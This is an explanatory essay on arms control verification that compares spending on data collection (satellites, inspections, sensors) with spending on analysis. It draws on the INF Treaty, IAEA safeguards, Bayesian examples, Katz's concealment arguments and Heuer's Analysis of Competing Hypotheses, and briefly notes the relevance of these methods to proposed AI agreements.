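# Information Collection versus Analysis in Arms Control Verification

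## What verification asks, and where collection ends and analysis begins

Arms control verification means judging from evidence whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. Governments have written verification into arms control treaties since the late 1950s, at first for Antarctica and later for nuclear tests, missiles, chemical weapons and civilian nuclear material. Researchers now ask whether the same methods could serve agreements on artificial intelligence. The evidence is never conclusive. Woolf (2011) writes in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a guide for the US Congress, that no treaty is "100% verifiable" and that each carries some risk of undetected cheating.

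So a verifier always has some doubt left, and usually some money or access it can use to reduce that doubt. Access, meaning what the other side will let foreigners see, can be scarcer than money. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) recounts that in early 1963 Washington wanted seven inspections a year to police a ban on underground nuclear tests, and Moscow offered three. If a verifier gets a little more money or access, should it use it to collect more data (another satellite, another few inspections) or to reason better about the data it already has (more analysts, research on how an earthquake's signal differs from an explosion's, a second team to challenge the first team's conclusion)?

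Whether more collection or more analysis would resolve a doubt depends largely on its cause. If nobody has looked at the right valley, more analysis won't help much. If two satellites have photographed a building and the analysts still can't agree what it is for, a third photograph probably won't help.

### Watching, working out, deciding

Collection is gathering data, whether from satellites, sensors, inspections, declarations, open sources or people. Monitoring is the narrower task of observing the activities an agreement covers, before anyone judges compliance. Analysis is working out what the collected data show, including which explanations they rule out. Verification includes all three and ends in a judgement about compliance.

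The case of a Russian cruise missile shows where collection ends and analysis begins. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. But it allowed a party to test a missile over those distances from a fixed launcher on land if the party did not intend to base the missile on the ground. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's late 2018 briefing, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Russia first flew its new 9M729 missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either kind of test could pass as legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a missile that could reach the banned ranges from a mobile launcher on land.

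Tracking the flights was monitoring. Analysis was recognising that both sets of flights involved one missile, and that nobody tests a ship's missile from a mobile ground launcher. Deciding that this broke the treaty was a separate step. Coats said that the policy agencies are responsible for such determinations, while the intelligence agencies analyse the activity. Washington has held Russia in violation since 2014. Russia denied it and said the missile could not fly that far. Coats gave the reasoning without the flight data, so an outsider can follow the inference but can't check it.

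Another ten flights from the fixed launcher would have added almost nothing, because they fit the innocent explanation as well as the guilty one. The flights from the mobile launcher were diagnostic evidence, meaning they were much more likely under one explanation than under the others.

Everyone who writes about verification seems to accept that the last step is political. SIPRI's *Verification*, a mid-1980s book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, observes that people usually agree fairly easily on what the evidence shows and much less easily on what it means. The American system formally separates the two. When a president submits a treaty, the Senate receives a formal verification assessment from the State Department and, in all likelihood, a monitoring assessment from the intelligence agencies, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). A panel of government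 experts at the United Nations (2007) agreed that international bodies may do the checking but that the states in the treaty remain responsible for the verdict.

Collection and analysis overlap. High-resolution satellites photograph only the targets people choose, so a picture of a suspicious building often exists because an analyst already suspected something. Analysts also go back for more data, sometimes by simply asking the suspected state to explain itself, which SIPRI calls an excellent method that governments use too seldom. Woolf notes that extra information can clear up an ambiguity, but can also complicate the analysis if it is unreliable or conflicts with what analysts already have.

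### The main kinds of collection

The first three items below are national technical means, the remote monitoring that a state conducts itself without entering the other state's territory.

- Photographic satellites take pictures of bases, factories and building sites from orbit.
- Radars and radio receivers follow missile tests and pick up telemetry, the data that a missile transmits about its own flight.
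- Seismographs record the shaking from an underground explosion, and from earthquakes too.
- In declarations and data exchanges, a state reports its own weapons, material or sites, which gives the others something to check.
- Inspectors visit agreed places to count, measure, take samples and question staff.
- Cameras and sensors at a site keep watch between visits.
- Open sources run from scientific journals to commercial satellite pictures.
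- Human sources, such as agents or defecting scientists, can report plans that no camera records.

### Safeguards and arms control

Nuclear verification has two major forms, and writers on AI who borrow from it tend to switch between them without distinguishing them. Panda and McKeon (2026), who have long experience in nuclear policy, make this complaint in *Trust, but P(verify)*.

Safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes within a state to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) explains that each member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons agrees to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The agency aims to notice in good time if a significant quantity of material leaves the civilian programme.

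In arms control verification, states monitor each other's compliance with agreements, typically to limit weapons they still hold or to stop testing them. Methods vary by treaty. The INF Treaty stationed foreign monitors permanently outside a missile assembly plant in each country, while the stations built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty work entirely from a distance.

The difference affects what a verifier would want to acquire. A safeguards inspector checks the accounts of a state that has promised to have no nuclear weapons, and works for an agency with a standing right to be there. An arms control inspector looks for breaches of a numerical limit on the territory of a military rival, and on every visit also learns something about forces that the treaty doesn't cover. Extra access is therefore a greater security risk for the host in arms control, and the host will resist it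 more.

AI proposals draw on both arms control and safeguards. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews three types of nuclear agreement together and lists problems they share with AI. Controlling companies and accounting for a whole country's dual-use goods are safeguards problems, while outwitting a well-resourced adversary is at least as much an arms control problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes its leading example from the INF Treaty, where detectors told one type of missile from another by the neutrons it gave off. The agreement imagined in War on the Rocks is arms control because it is between the United States and China, but its declared training runs, chip inventories and joint secretariat look much like safeguards. Mixing the two may be sensible, but it is a mistake to treat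 the success of one as evidence that the other would work.

Only the safeguards system is currently running at full scale. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, as the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes.

### Missed violations and false alarms

A verifier can miss a violation or raise a false alarm by reporting one that didn't happen, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. For example, a listening station that searches a rival's communications for a short list of words flags few innocent messages but overlooks many that matter. A long list flags more messages than the analysts can handle. SIPRI holds that the only way to prevent false alarms at any given stage is to make that stage less sensitive to real violations.

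A partial solution is to keep the sensors sensitive and have people sort the alarms afterwards. Sorting takes more skill and time the further a false alarm travels before someone catches it. Buying sensitive sensors without also paying for analysts to handle the alarms therefore probably wastes some of the money.

Suppose that, before any sensor reports, there is a 5% chance that a state is cheating. A sensor catches 90% of violations, but it also sounds in 10% of cases where there is no violation. If it sounds, the chance that the state is cheating is about 32%, well below the sensor's 90% detection rate. Among 1,000 states in the same position, 50 would be cheating, and the sensor would sound for 45 of them. It would also sound for 95 of the 950 complying states, so 45 of the 140 alarms would be real.

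The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. It multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio to get the revised odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a party is cheating, divided by its probability if the party is not. Here it is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9.

starting odds 5 : 95 = 1 : 19  
after one alarm 9 : 19, or 32%

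If a second sensor with the same error rates also sounds, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the odds of cheating rise by another factor of 9, to 81 : 19, or an 81% chance.

But if both sensors take their readings from the same faulty feed, the second will repeat the first one's error. Once the first has sounded, the second will sound whether or not anyone is cheating, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of a violation stays at 32%. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms and still catches 90% of the real violations, its ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and the chance rises only to 46%.

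In each of these situations, the verifier sees two alarms from two sensors. The gap between 32% and 81% comes entirely from how the sensors fail, which no one can tell from the alarms. Finding out requires studying the sensors, and a verifier who already has two may gain more from that study than from a third sensor.

If the operators retune the first sensor to a stricter setting, it might give false alarms in only 1% of innocent cases but catch only 60% of violations. One alarm would then raise the chance of cheating to 76%, but the sensor would miss 20 cheats among the 1,000 states, up from five. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a cheating state can do while undetected and how an innocent state responds to an accusation.

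The starting figure matters a great deal too. After a single alarm from the original sensor, a government that began at 1% should end at about 8%, and one that began at 20% should end at about 69%. Woolf shows how much the starting figure depends on the political climate. In the 1970s and 1980s many Americans assumed that the Soviet Union would want to cheat. Some imagined elaborate schemes, and negotiators then designed monitoring provisions to expose them. In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told senators that a new treaty with Russia on strategic warheads needed no detailed verification, because neither side had an interest in evading it.

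Error rates are not known this precisely for real treaties. Engineers measure a sensor's performance on known events, but a cheat works hard to make violations look different from those events.

### Declared sites and undeclared ones

The arithmetic also depends on the sensor monitoring the place where the cheating would happen. That is a reasonable assumption for a declared site, since the state has said what is there and inspectors compare the claim with what they find. An undeclared site is an unreported place where covered activity goes on, and finding one is a different task from checking a declaration.

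If there is only a one-in-five chance that the sensor covers the right place, and it sounds at its usual false-alarm rate elsewhere, it will sound in 26% of cheating cases and 10% of innocent ones. An alarm then raises the chance of cheating from 5% to just 12%. Uncertain coverage changes the meaning of silence even more. Silence cuts the chance of cheating from 5% to about 0.6% when the sensor certainly covers the site, but only to about 4% when it probably doesn't. Similarly, a long run of clean inspections at declared sites is strong evidence that those sites comply, but rather weak evidence that the country as a whole does.

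The IAEA's conclusions follow this division. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that for 31 states with only the basic safeguards agreement in force, the agency could conclude for 2024 only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. To reach a broader conclusion that also covers undeclared material, the agency needs the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, and time to evaluate what it learns. In a statement to the agency's board in June 2026, the European Union counted 75 states for which the agency had reached the broader conclusion, and 63 more that had accepted the protocol and were still under evaluation.

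Access helps only if inspectors know where to go. Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that international inspectorates have the legitimacy to enter a country and confirm or disprove a specific allegation, while national intelligence agencies are better at detecting the first signs of something hidden. The United Nations panel warned that even with a good tip, inspectors must reach the site before the state has removed the traces, and must get unimpeded access once they arrive.

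Experts disagree on how to use additional money or access. Some would collect more, because nobody can analyse a site that nobody has looked at, and wider coverage also deters some cheating. Others would improve analysis, because, as the CIA veteran Richards Heuer argued, extra information often makes analysts more confident without making them more accurate. Still others would collect only what is needed to catch serious violations of the agreement in time. They draw on an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, taken up in War on the Rocks, that the access that shows compliance can also expose weaknesses for a rival to exploit. These views give different advice about past events such as the disputes over Soviet seismic records, Iraq's hidden nuclear programme and the weapons that Iraq turned out not to have in 2003. Anyone who wants to apply the views to AI should first test them against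 those events.

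## The case for collecting more

Advocates of more collection have largely got what they wanted. In the 1970s the United States checked Soviet compliance almost entirely from a distance, because Moscow refused to admit inspectors. In 1991 the Office of Technology Assessment told Congress in *Verification Technologies* that on-site inspections had become a regular feature of arms control agreements.

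Much of the push for more collection came from American conservatives who distrusted the Soviet Union. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), a Heritage Foundation paper, recounts how the Reagan administration replaced the old standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, which emphasised inspection. Dewey called on-site inspection "a crucial requirement for most arms agreements". He also wanted challenge inspections, which would let the inspecting country enter any suspected facility promptly, at a time and place of its choosing. The officials who widened nuclear safeguards in the 1990s had a different background, but they reached a similar conclusion after inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in 1991, and this led to the Additional Protocol.

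The case for collecting more draws on a theorem about information, the fact that analysts can't study what nobody has recorded, the difficulty of lying consistently, and deterrence.

### Why extra information shouldn't hurt

In 1953 the American statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem that makes the case for collecting more in its purest form, though he wasn't writing about arms control. Blackwell treated a source of information as a table that gives the probability of each possible signal in each possible state of the world, such as "complying" or "cheating".

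Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took over a definition from three other mathematicians: one source is more informative than another if a decision-maker can use it to match any result attainable with the other, whatever the stakes. The 1953 theorem pins down when this happens. Source A is at least as informative as source B, for every starting probability and every set of choices and payoffs, if and only if B is a garbling of A. A garbling is what comes out when someone takes A's signal and scrambles it by a random rule that ignores the true state of the world. In symbols, for every signal b and every state θ:

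P_B(b | θ) = Σ_a g(b | a) × P_A(a | θ)

Here g(b | a) is the probability that the scrambling turns signal a into signal b, and it is the same in every state. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014) explain in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* that the theorem compares the highest expected reward a rational agent can get from each source.

One sensor is always a garbling of two, because a verifier with both can ignore one. So a verifier with both does at least as well on average as a verifier with one, although a particular reading can still mislead.

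Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 states are cheating, and that a sensor catches 90% of violations but also sounds in 10% of innocent cases. A government must decide which states to accuse, and it counts a missed cheat and a false accusation as equally bad. After one alarm, the chance that a state is cheating is only 32%, so the government's best policy is to accuse nobody. It then makes 50 mistakes, as many as it would with no sensor. If it adds a second sensor with the same error rates and independent errors, it should accuse a state whenever both sound. On average, it then misses 9.5 cheats and wrongly accuses 9.5 innocent states, for a total of 19 mistakes. If the second sensor only copies the first, the total stays at 50.

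This is a weaker claim than the mosaic theory, which holds that a clear picture emerges once an analyst has enough pieces of information. Blackwell's proof also applies only to a reasoner who gets the data free, uses it correctly and faces no opponent who reacts. In practice, verifiers usually do not meet all three conditions.

Collecting data takes money, access and analysts' time. Around 1970, Amrom Katz, a reconnaissance specialist who later headed verification at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, evidently wrote a secret memo to the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites. He noted that the United States took much more film than it examined in detail. In that situation, another roll of film either goes unexamined or takes an analyst away from other work.

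A fixed budget also means that adding one source requires giving up another. Blackwell's result is much less useful for these choices because many pairs of sources can't be ranked. For example, neither the sensor above nor a stricter one that catches 60% of violations with 1% false alarms is a garbling of the other. Which one a government should prefer depends on how much it minds a missed violation compared with a false accusation.

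Misused data can be worse than no data. If the government with one sensor accused every state that set off an alarm, it would miss 5 cheats and wrongly accuse 95 innocent states, making twice as many mistakes as it would with no sensor. This example does not show how often real analysts make this error.

Blackwell's tables are fixed, but a state that learns what a satellite can see may change what it shows. Gordon Humphrey, a US senator who opposed SALT II, the 1979 treaty to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, suspected that this had happened. In *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (1980), he thought that Soviet spies had compromised two important American satellites, and that this may have encouraged the Soviet Union to encrypt its missile telemetry and improve its camouflage. A state can also refuse to sign an agreement that would reveal too much,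 which may leave the verifier with less data than a more modest agreement would have provided.

### What no sensor has touched

Analysts can reason only about what someone has recorded. Inspection arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a country declares N sites, d of them are in violation, and inspectors visit n sites chosen at random. The chance that they visit at least one site in violation is:

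1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites out of N, and C(N−d, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites that are all clean. If 5 of 100 declared sites are in violation, inspecting 20 sites gives about a 68% chance of detection, and inspecting 40 gives about 93%.

If the violation is at an undeclared site, d is zero for the declared list, so the chance of detection is zero even if inspectors visit all 100 declared sites.

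The formula holds only if inspectors recognise any violation at a site they visit. If they recognise it only half the time, 20 visits give a 41% chance of detection, and they need 40 visits to get back to about 68%. So at declared sites, more visits can make up for less skill, and vice versa, at a fairly clear rate. Inspectors never visit undeclared sites, so greater skill doesn't help there.

Dewey had Soviet missiles in mind. The SS-20 was a mobile missile and the main Soviet weapon that the INF negotiators wanted to remove. American satellites counted the canisters and garages that housed it, not the missiles themselves. In 1986 the Joint Chiefs of Staff admitted that 36 SS-20 launchers were "currently unlocated". Dewey also worried about the starting totals, since Moscow published none and merely accepted or rejected Western figures. Suppose it accepted an estimate of 440 launchers when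 it really had 800. It could then halve the agreed figure by destroying 220, and keep 580. (Dewey gives the remainder as 400, which would be right only if Moscow halved its true total.)

A total ban makes counting easier because one sighting proves a violation, but it doesn't help if the missiles are out of sight. A critic of the INF Treaty objected in Reason's *Trust But Verify* that, under the ban, American intelligence only had to make sure it never saw an SS-20, and the Soviet Union might keep them hidden.

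Dewey's example of a site that did go unseen is a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required countries to place early-warning radars at the edge of their territory. This one stood some 465 miles from the nearest border, and American intelligence missed it for about 18 months because, Dewey writes, it didn't know it should be looking. He blames the habit of concentrating limited resources on a few important places. If he is right, the remedy was more coverage. But Katz's complaint about unexamined film raises the possibility that a satellite had photographed the site and nobody had studied the picture, in which case the shortage was of analysts. Dewey doesn't give enough detail to show which explanation is correct.

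In his memo, Katz described a more ambitious scheme for hiding missiles. Light factories look similar from above all over the world, and American satellites could see nothing at night. A Soviet crew could therefore carry on ordinary work around the inside edge of a factory by day, dig a hole in the middle at night, and lower a large missile into it. Katz suggested that Moscow might do this 500 times.

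Katz's audiences usually replied that the Soviet Union might hide ten missiles but not 500, because somebody would find one. That would be right if the chances of finding each missile were independent. With a 1% chance for each, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. Katz answered that the chances are not independent. If one method hides all 500, they will tend to stay hidden together, and in the extreme case the chance of finding any is still 1%. Relying on one method is also risky for the cheat, since a single defector who explained it could expose the whole force. Katz doubted that Washington could use such a tip, because it would probably have given up the right to inspect. His doubt is an argument for Dewey's challenge inspections.

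American intelligence was less worried. A *National Intelligence Estimate* from the 1960s, published by the U.S. State Department, judged it improbable that the Soviet Union could conceal strategic weapons in significant numbers. Neither side had measured how well concealment worked. Katz had spent a dozen years urging an experiment he called Hiders and Finders, but nobody had run it. One team would secretly build a missile site somewhere in a quarter of a million square miles of the United States while another team searched for it.

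### Katz's remark

Katz summed up this worry in a sentence that other writers have repeated: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The earliest known printing is in a newspaper column of 23 April 1979, *After SALT-2 Pact Can America Keep Tabs on Russian Violations?*, where Moss (1979) has "Russians" instead of "Soviets", calls the sentence Katz's basic argument, and refers readers to a new monograph by Katz. Everard quotes the "Soviets" version in *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis on the politics of arms control, and cites page 212 of Katz's chapter "The Fabric of Verification", in a book that William Potter edited in 1980. The attribution looks sound, though Katz may have worded the sentence in more than one way.

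The sentence is true by definition, because anything the Americans had found would not have been successfully hidden. This is as true of any other country as it is of the Soviet Union.

Still, it corrects a mistake. The known cases of Soviet concealment are the ones that failed, so they are a poor guide to how often concealment succeeds. A CIA report that Katz reviewed had described Soviet attempts to deceive photographic satellites as infrequent and mostly poor. But the CIA could count only the attempts it had noticed, and Katz wondered whether Moscow wanted Americans to draw that conclusion. His remark is a good reason not to estimate the chance of cheating as close to zero just because no violations have been found when coverage is thin.

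Katz's remark that the Americans have never found anything the Soviets successfully hid does not support any particular accusation. It would be true whether a state had hidden nothing or had hidden 500 missiles well. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a government that began with a 5% suspicion should still have a 5% suspicion. Katz wrote that he was not claiming that the Soviet Union had done such things, only that somebody should examine the assumptions beneath a treaty.

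### The cost of a consistent lie

When a state keeps its agreements, its declarations, its radio traffic and the satellite pictures of its bases agree because they all reflect the same facts. A state that is cheating has to make them agree, and each additional independent channel gives it more evidence to keep consistent. If each channel has a 30% chance of exposing the deception, and the channels fail independently, two channels have a 51% chance of exposing it and four have a 76% chance.

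It can be easy to deceive observers who rely on a single source of information. At an air display in July 1955, Western visitors watched 29 Soviet intercontinental bombers fly past in three groups. Later estimates put the number in service at ten (Mihalka, 1982, *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*). The visitors had only what they saw from the stand, which matched what Western forecasters already expected.

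Fooling several channels at once takes much more work than fooling one. Mihalka quotes Ladislav Bittman, who once headed the Czechoslovak disinformation section, on a 1963 operation to mislead NATO about the strength of the Czechoslovak army. The general staff gave distorted information to the country's press, while hundreds of double agents received matching material. The general staff also had to build dummy missile ramps and stage a false transfer of army units. Bittman called the operation very costly.

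Additional channels make a lie harder to sustain, but a government that wants it badly enough may still manage, as Czechoslovakia did. The double agents also show that counting sources can be misleading. Western services may have thought they had hundreds of informants, but Czechoslovak intelligence supplied the false material to all of them, so the informants were in effect a single source.

A country can often block an intelligence channel more easily than it can send false information through it. In the early 1960s, according to the article *Disinformation*, American confidence rested on intercepting nearly all the telemetry from Soviet missile tests. Moscow began encrypting telemetry on a large scale in 1974. By 1980, Humphrey complained, the United States had also lost its listening posts in Iran, just as SALT II required finer measurements. The treaty allowed new missiles to exceed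 old ones by 5% in volume, but American estimates of the old ones were reportedly uncertain by about 10%. Such losses are a good reason to want several kinds of channel rather than more of one kind. SIPRI observes that evidence of a possible violation rarely comes only from equipment devoted to verification.

### The chance of being caught

More collection may also deter violations. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught. If p is the chance of being caught, the state gains on average from cheating only when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, or when p is below G / (G + L). If L is twice G, this threshold is one-third. With 100 declared sites and 5 in violation, eight random inspections are enough to raise p above the threshold.

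A state that cheats at only one site has just an 8% chance of being caught by those eight inspections, though it presumably gains less. Many supporters of arms control accept that. Scientific American's *Getting Out of the Starting Block* holds that verification should deter militarily significant violations. Some thought the United States had already met a similar standard without inspectors. Scientific American's *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement*, from February 1979, argues that American surveillance was ample to detect any attempt to gain a significant military advantage.

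Deterrence depends on how likely a state thinks detection is, which may differ from the true likelihood. Visible collection could therefore deter more than its measured performance suggests, and secret collection less.

Dewey, who wanted more inspection than almost anyone, rejected the simple version of this argument. He considered the belief that the mere possibility of detection deters cheating one of the false assumptions of the 1970s. The United States had detected the Soviet Union's Krasnoyarsk radar and a forbidden new missile, but Moscow had faced almost no penalty. In the formula, L was close to zero, so any chance of detection short of certainty left cheating worthwhile. Katz had foreseen this problem, arguing that no American government would lightly abandon a treaty over a violation after years of work on it, so the threat to do so was almost empty.

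Although Humphrey complained about lost satellites and listening posts, he thought the most serious problems of verification were analysis and enforcement. The Soviet Union first flew its SS-19 missile in early 1973, before the large-scale encryption and while the Iranian posts were still working. American analysts took until early 1975 to estimate its size with enough confidence to question Moscow about it. Humphrey also said the United States had undercounted Soviet missiles under the first SALT agreement, mostly because of bad analysis.

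## The case for better analysis

The best-known argument for putting analysis ahead of collection comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of why the United States failed to foresee Japan's attack on its Pacific Fleet in December 1941, even though it could read Japan's secret diplomatic messages. She concluded that Washington had plenty of relevant material. "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy," she wrote, as quoted in her New York Sun obituary, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*.

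Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the reports that pointed to the attack, from noise, the much larger mass of conflicting or mistaken reports around them. People in national security circles call the difficulty of telling them apart "the Roberta Wohlstetter problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. Officials expected Japan to attack somewhere, perhaps in the Philippines, Malaya or Alaska. A decoded message showing that Tokyo was preparing for war made war seem more likely, but it was about equally consistent with an attack on any of those targets.

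Signals are much easier to pick out afterwards. In January 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a report from Peru's minister there that Japan would attempt a mass attack on Pearl Harbor if trouble came. The report now looks like the vital clue, but at the time it was second-hand talk from a diplomat. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* notes that Washington lacked the sources in Japan to investigate it, which was a gap in collection.

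*A New View of Pearl Harbor*, Parker's study of the US Navy's codebreakers, also found that the Navy had intercepted thousands of Japanese naval messages it could not read, because its few codebreakers and linguists were mostly working on diplomatic traffic. The unread messages included details of the strike force's organisation, objective and whereabouts. Parker thinks it possible, even probable, that reading them promptly would have altered the early course of the war.

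So Wohlstetter was wrong that officials had all they needed. But more radio interception would only have added to the backlog of unread intercepts, much like the satellite film that Katz complained nobody examined. The Navy was short of people who could turn intercepts into evidence, and hiring them would have meant spending on analysis.

### Four types of new information

Richards Heuer generalized the lesson of such failures in a 1979 article for the CIA's internal journal, later reprinted in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer 1999). He complained that the United States invested heavily in collection systems and comparatively little in analysis. Drawing on experiments with experts such as racing tipsters and clinical psychologists, he argued that once experienced analysts have the minimum information they need for an informed judgement, more information generally makes them more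 confident but no more accurate.

His explanation starts from the analyst's mental model, the set of assumptions about which factors matter and how they relate. He sorted new information into four types, which are easiest to see with a suspected weapons plant:

- More detail about a factor already in the analysis. The analyst knows the plant has guards, and a new photograph shows when they change shift.
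- An additional factor, such as the number of new houses nearby.
- A changed value for a factor already in the analysis. The plant uses three times as much electricity as the analyst thought.
- Information about which factors matter. The analyst learns that a new kind of machine needs very little electricity, so low power use no longer clears a building.

Heuer held that accuracy depends on knowing which factors matter and getting their values right. In his view, extra detail and additional factors have a negligible effect because analysts base their judgements on a few dominant factors, fewer than they realise. Yet most of the raw material that reaches analysts is of this kind, and its bulk makes a conclusion feel well supported.

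Heuer admitted that a single report about a new factor, such as an authoritative account of a planned coup, can transform a judgement, but he classed that report as a changed value or as information about what matters. If every helpful report is assigned to one of the useful types, the claim that only those types help is almost true by definition.

No one can be sure of a report's type before it arrives, either. A satellite pass ordered for extra detail might reveal that the plant's power line isn't connected to anything. Planners can still use the classification to ask, before they order a pass, whether any likely result would change their estimate, and no likely finding about the guards' shift times would.

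### The mosaic and the diagnosis

Heuer thought the mosaic theory provided part of the rationale for large technical collection systems. Under this theory, it makes sense to collect and store every piece of information because nobody knows in advance which one will complete the picture.

He objected that analysts don't work this way. They often find pieces that fit several pictures, and they typically form a picture first and then select pieces to match. He borrowed the term satisficing for analysts' usual habit of settling on the most likely explanation, checking that the evidence fits it and stopping there. Most evidence fits several explanations, so the check is easy to pass. If analysts with this habit receive more pieces, they will probably use them to fill in the picture they already have.

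Heuer preferred to compare analysis to medical diagnosis. A doctor notes symptoms, thinks of illnesses that could cause them, and orders tests to distinguish between the illnesses. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. On this model, whoever assigns satellites and inspectors should start from the rival explanations and look for evidence that would appear under one but not the others. This still requires collection, but with a narrower focus.

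The analogy with medicine makes intelligence work look a little more reliable than it is. Patients rarely fake their symptoms, and doctors often find out whether a treatment worked. Heuer himself stressed that analysts get little systematic feedback, and a treaty verifier who wrongly clears a state may never learn of the mistake.

Not all of Heuer's admirers accepted his conclusion about collection. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of the CIA's analysis directorate who had also managed its arms control work, wrote the foreword to Heuer's book. He singled out the chapter on extra information for praise, but wrote that his thirty-odd years in intelligence had left him believing there is "no such thing as too much information or expertise". He thought both were necessary but not sufficient.

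### Three explanations for one building

Heuer's remedy was a procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Analysts begin by listing every reasonable explanation, preferably in a group whose members have different backgrounds, because they can't evaluate an explanation that nobody has listed. According to the National WWII Museum, the Americans' greatest blunder at Pearl Harbor was failing to imagine an attack on a heavily defended base. Next, analysts list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but don't.

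They then draw a matrix, with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and assess how well each item of evidence fits each explanation, one item at a time. They discard items that fit all the explanations equally and reword the explanations if necessary. Next, they judge the explanations by trying to refute them. Finally, they check how far the result depends on a few items that might be wrong or faked, report the likelihood of every explanation, and name future observations that would change the verdict.

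Suppose a state has promised not to enrich uranium, and a satellite finds a guarded building there that uses a lot of electricity. It might be a banned enrichment plant, an ordinary factory, or a decoy meant to waste inspectors' visits. Based on experience with similar buildings, the analysts initially put the chances at 5%, 90% and 5%, respectively. Heuer mostly filled his matrix with plus and minus signs, but he also allowed probabilities. The invented figures below give the probability of each piece of evidence under each explanation.

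| Evidence | Banned plant | Ordinary factory | Decoy | Chance of a banned plant so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence and guards | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Heavy power use | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Hardly any lorries | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 24% |
| Uranium traces in the soil outside | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 94% |

To get the last column, the analysts multiply each explanation's starting chance by its figures so far, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. After the third row, the products are 0.0216 for the banned plant, 0.0648 for the factory and 0.0054 for the decoy, so the banned plant's share is 24%. This is Bayes' rule with three explanations instead of two. It assumes that the items of evidence are independent under any one explanation.

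The analysts learn nothing from the fence, since this state fences all its large factories. Ten more photographs of it would leave the chance of a banned plant at 5%. The heavy power use may be what drew attention to the building, but it barely helps, because an ordinary factory would use as much. It is mainly evidence against a decoy. The lack of lorries matters more, since a factory has to bring in materials and ship out goods. The soil sample would nearly settle the question, so it is the most useful evidence to collect.

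Heuer suggested a rough rule that the explanation with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. The rule would mislead here because it ignores how rare banned plants are. If a figure of 0.2 or less counts as a minus, then after three rows the banned plant has none, while the factory and the decoy have one each. The banned plant therefore ranks first, although its chance is 24% and the factory's is 71%. An analyst can fix this by adding the rarity of banned plants as another row, since Heuer wanted background assumptions in the matrix, but someone who used the rule in a hurry could accuse an innocent state.

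The check for faked evidence is also worth doing here, because a state that built a decoy might scatter some uranium around it. If the decoy's figure in the last row is 0.5 instead of 0.01, the chance of a banned plant falls from 94% to 76%, and the chance of a decoy rises to 19%.

All these figures are guesses. The procedure can't improve a bad guess, but it lets two analysts who disagree find the row where their figures differ. Arkes and Kajdasz (2011) noted in *Intuitive Theories of Behavior* that researchers had not yet tested the procedure extensively.

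Heuer illustrated his method with India's nuclear tests of 1998. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. He argued that this treated the possibility of a test as disproved when it was only unproven. Analysts using his matrix would have listed the possibility that India planned to test and was hiding its preparations, and would have seen that a lack of visible preparations hardly counted against it. He advised anyone about to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether such evidence would realistically be visible.

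That is excellent advice for a treaty verifier, though Heuer gave it knowing that India had tested. Taken too far, it would let any accusation stand indefinitely, because a state that hides everything can look the same as one with nothing to hide. Heuer limited the advice by saying that analysts may drop the possibility of deception once a systematic search has found no sign of it.

### The cost of a wide search

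Simple arithmetic gives some support to Heuer's preference for narrow collection. Suppose a satellite survey screens 10,000 industrial sites for hidden plants, and two of the sites have one. The screening detects 90% of hidden plants and falsely flags 1% of innocent sites. On average, it will produce about 100 false leads and 1.8 real ones, so any given lead has less than a 2% chance of being real. A team that needs two weeks to check each lead would take almost four years to check them all. Extending the survey to another 10,000 innocent sites would add about 100 more false leads.

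A second test of a different kind, applied only to the leads and with its own 1% false-alarm rate, would leave about one false lead. This requires some extra collection, much as a doctor orders a follow-up test for patients who screen positive.

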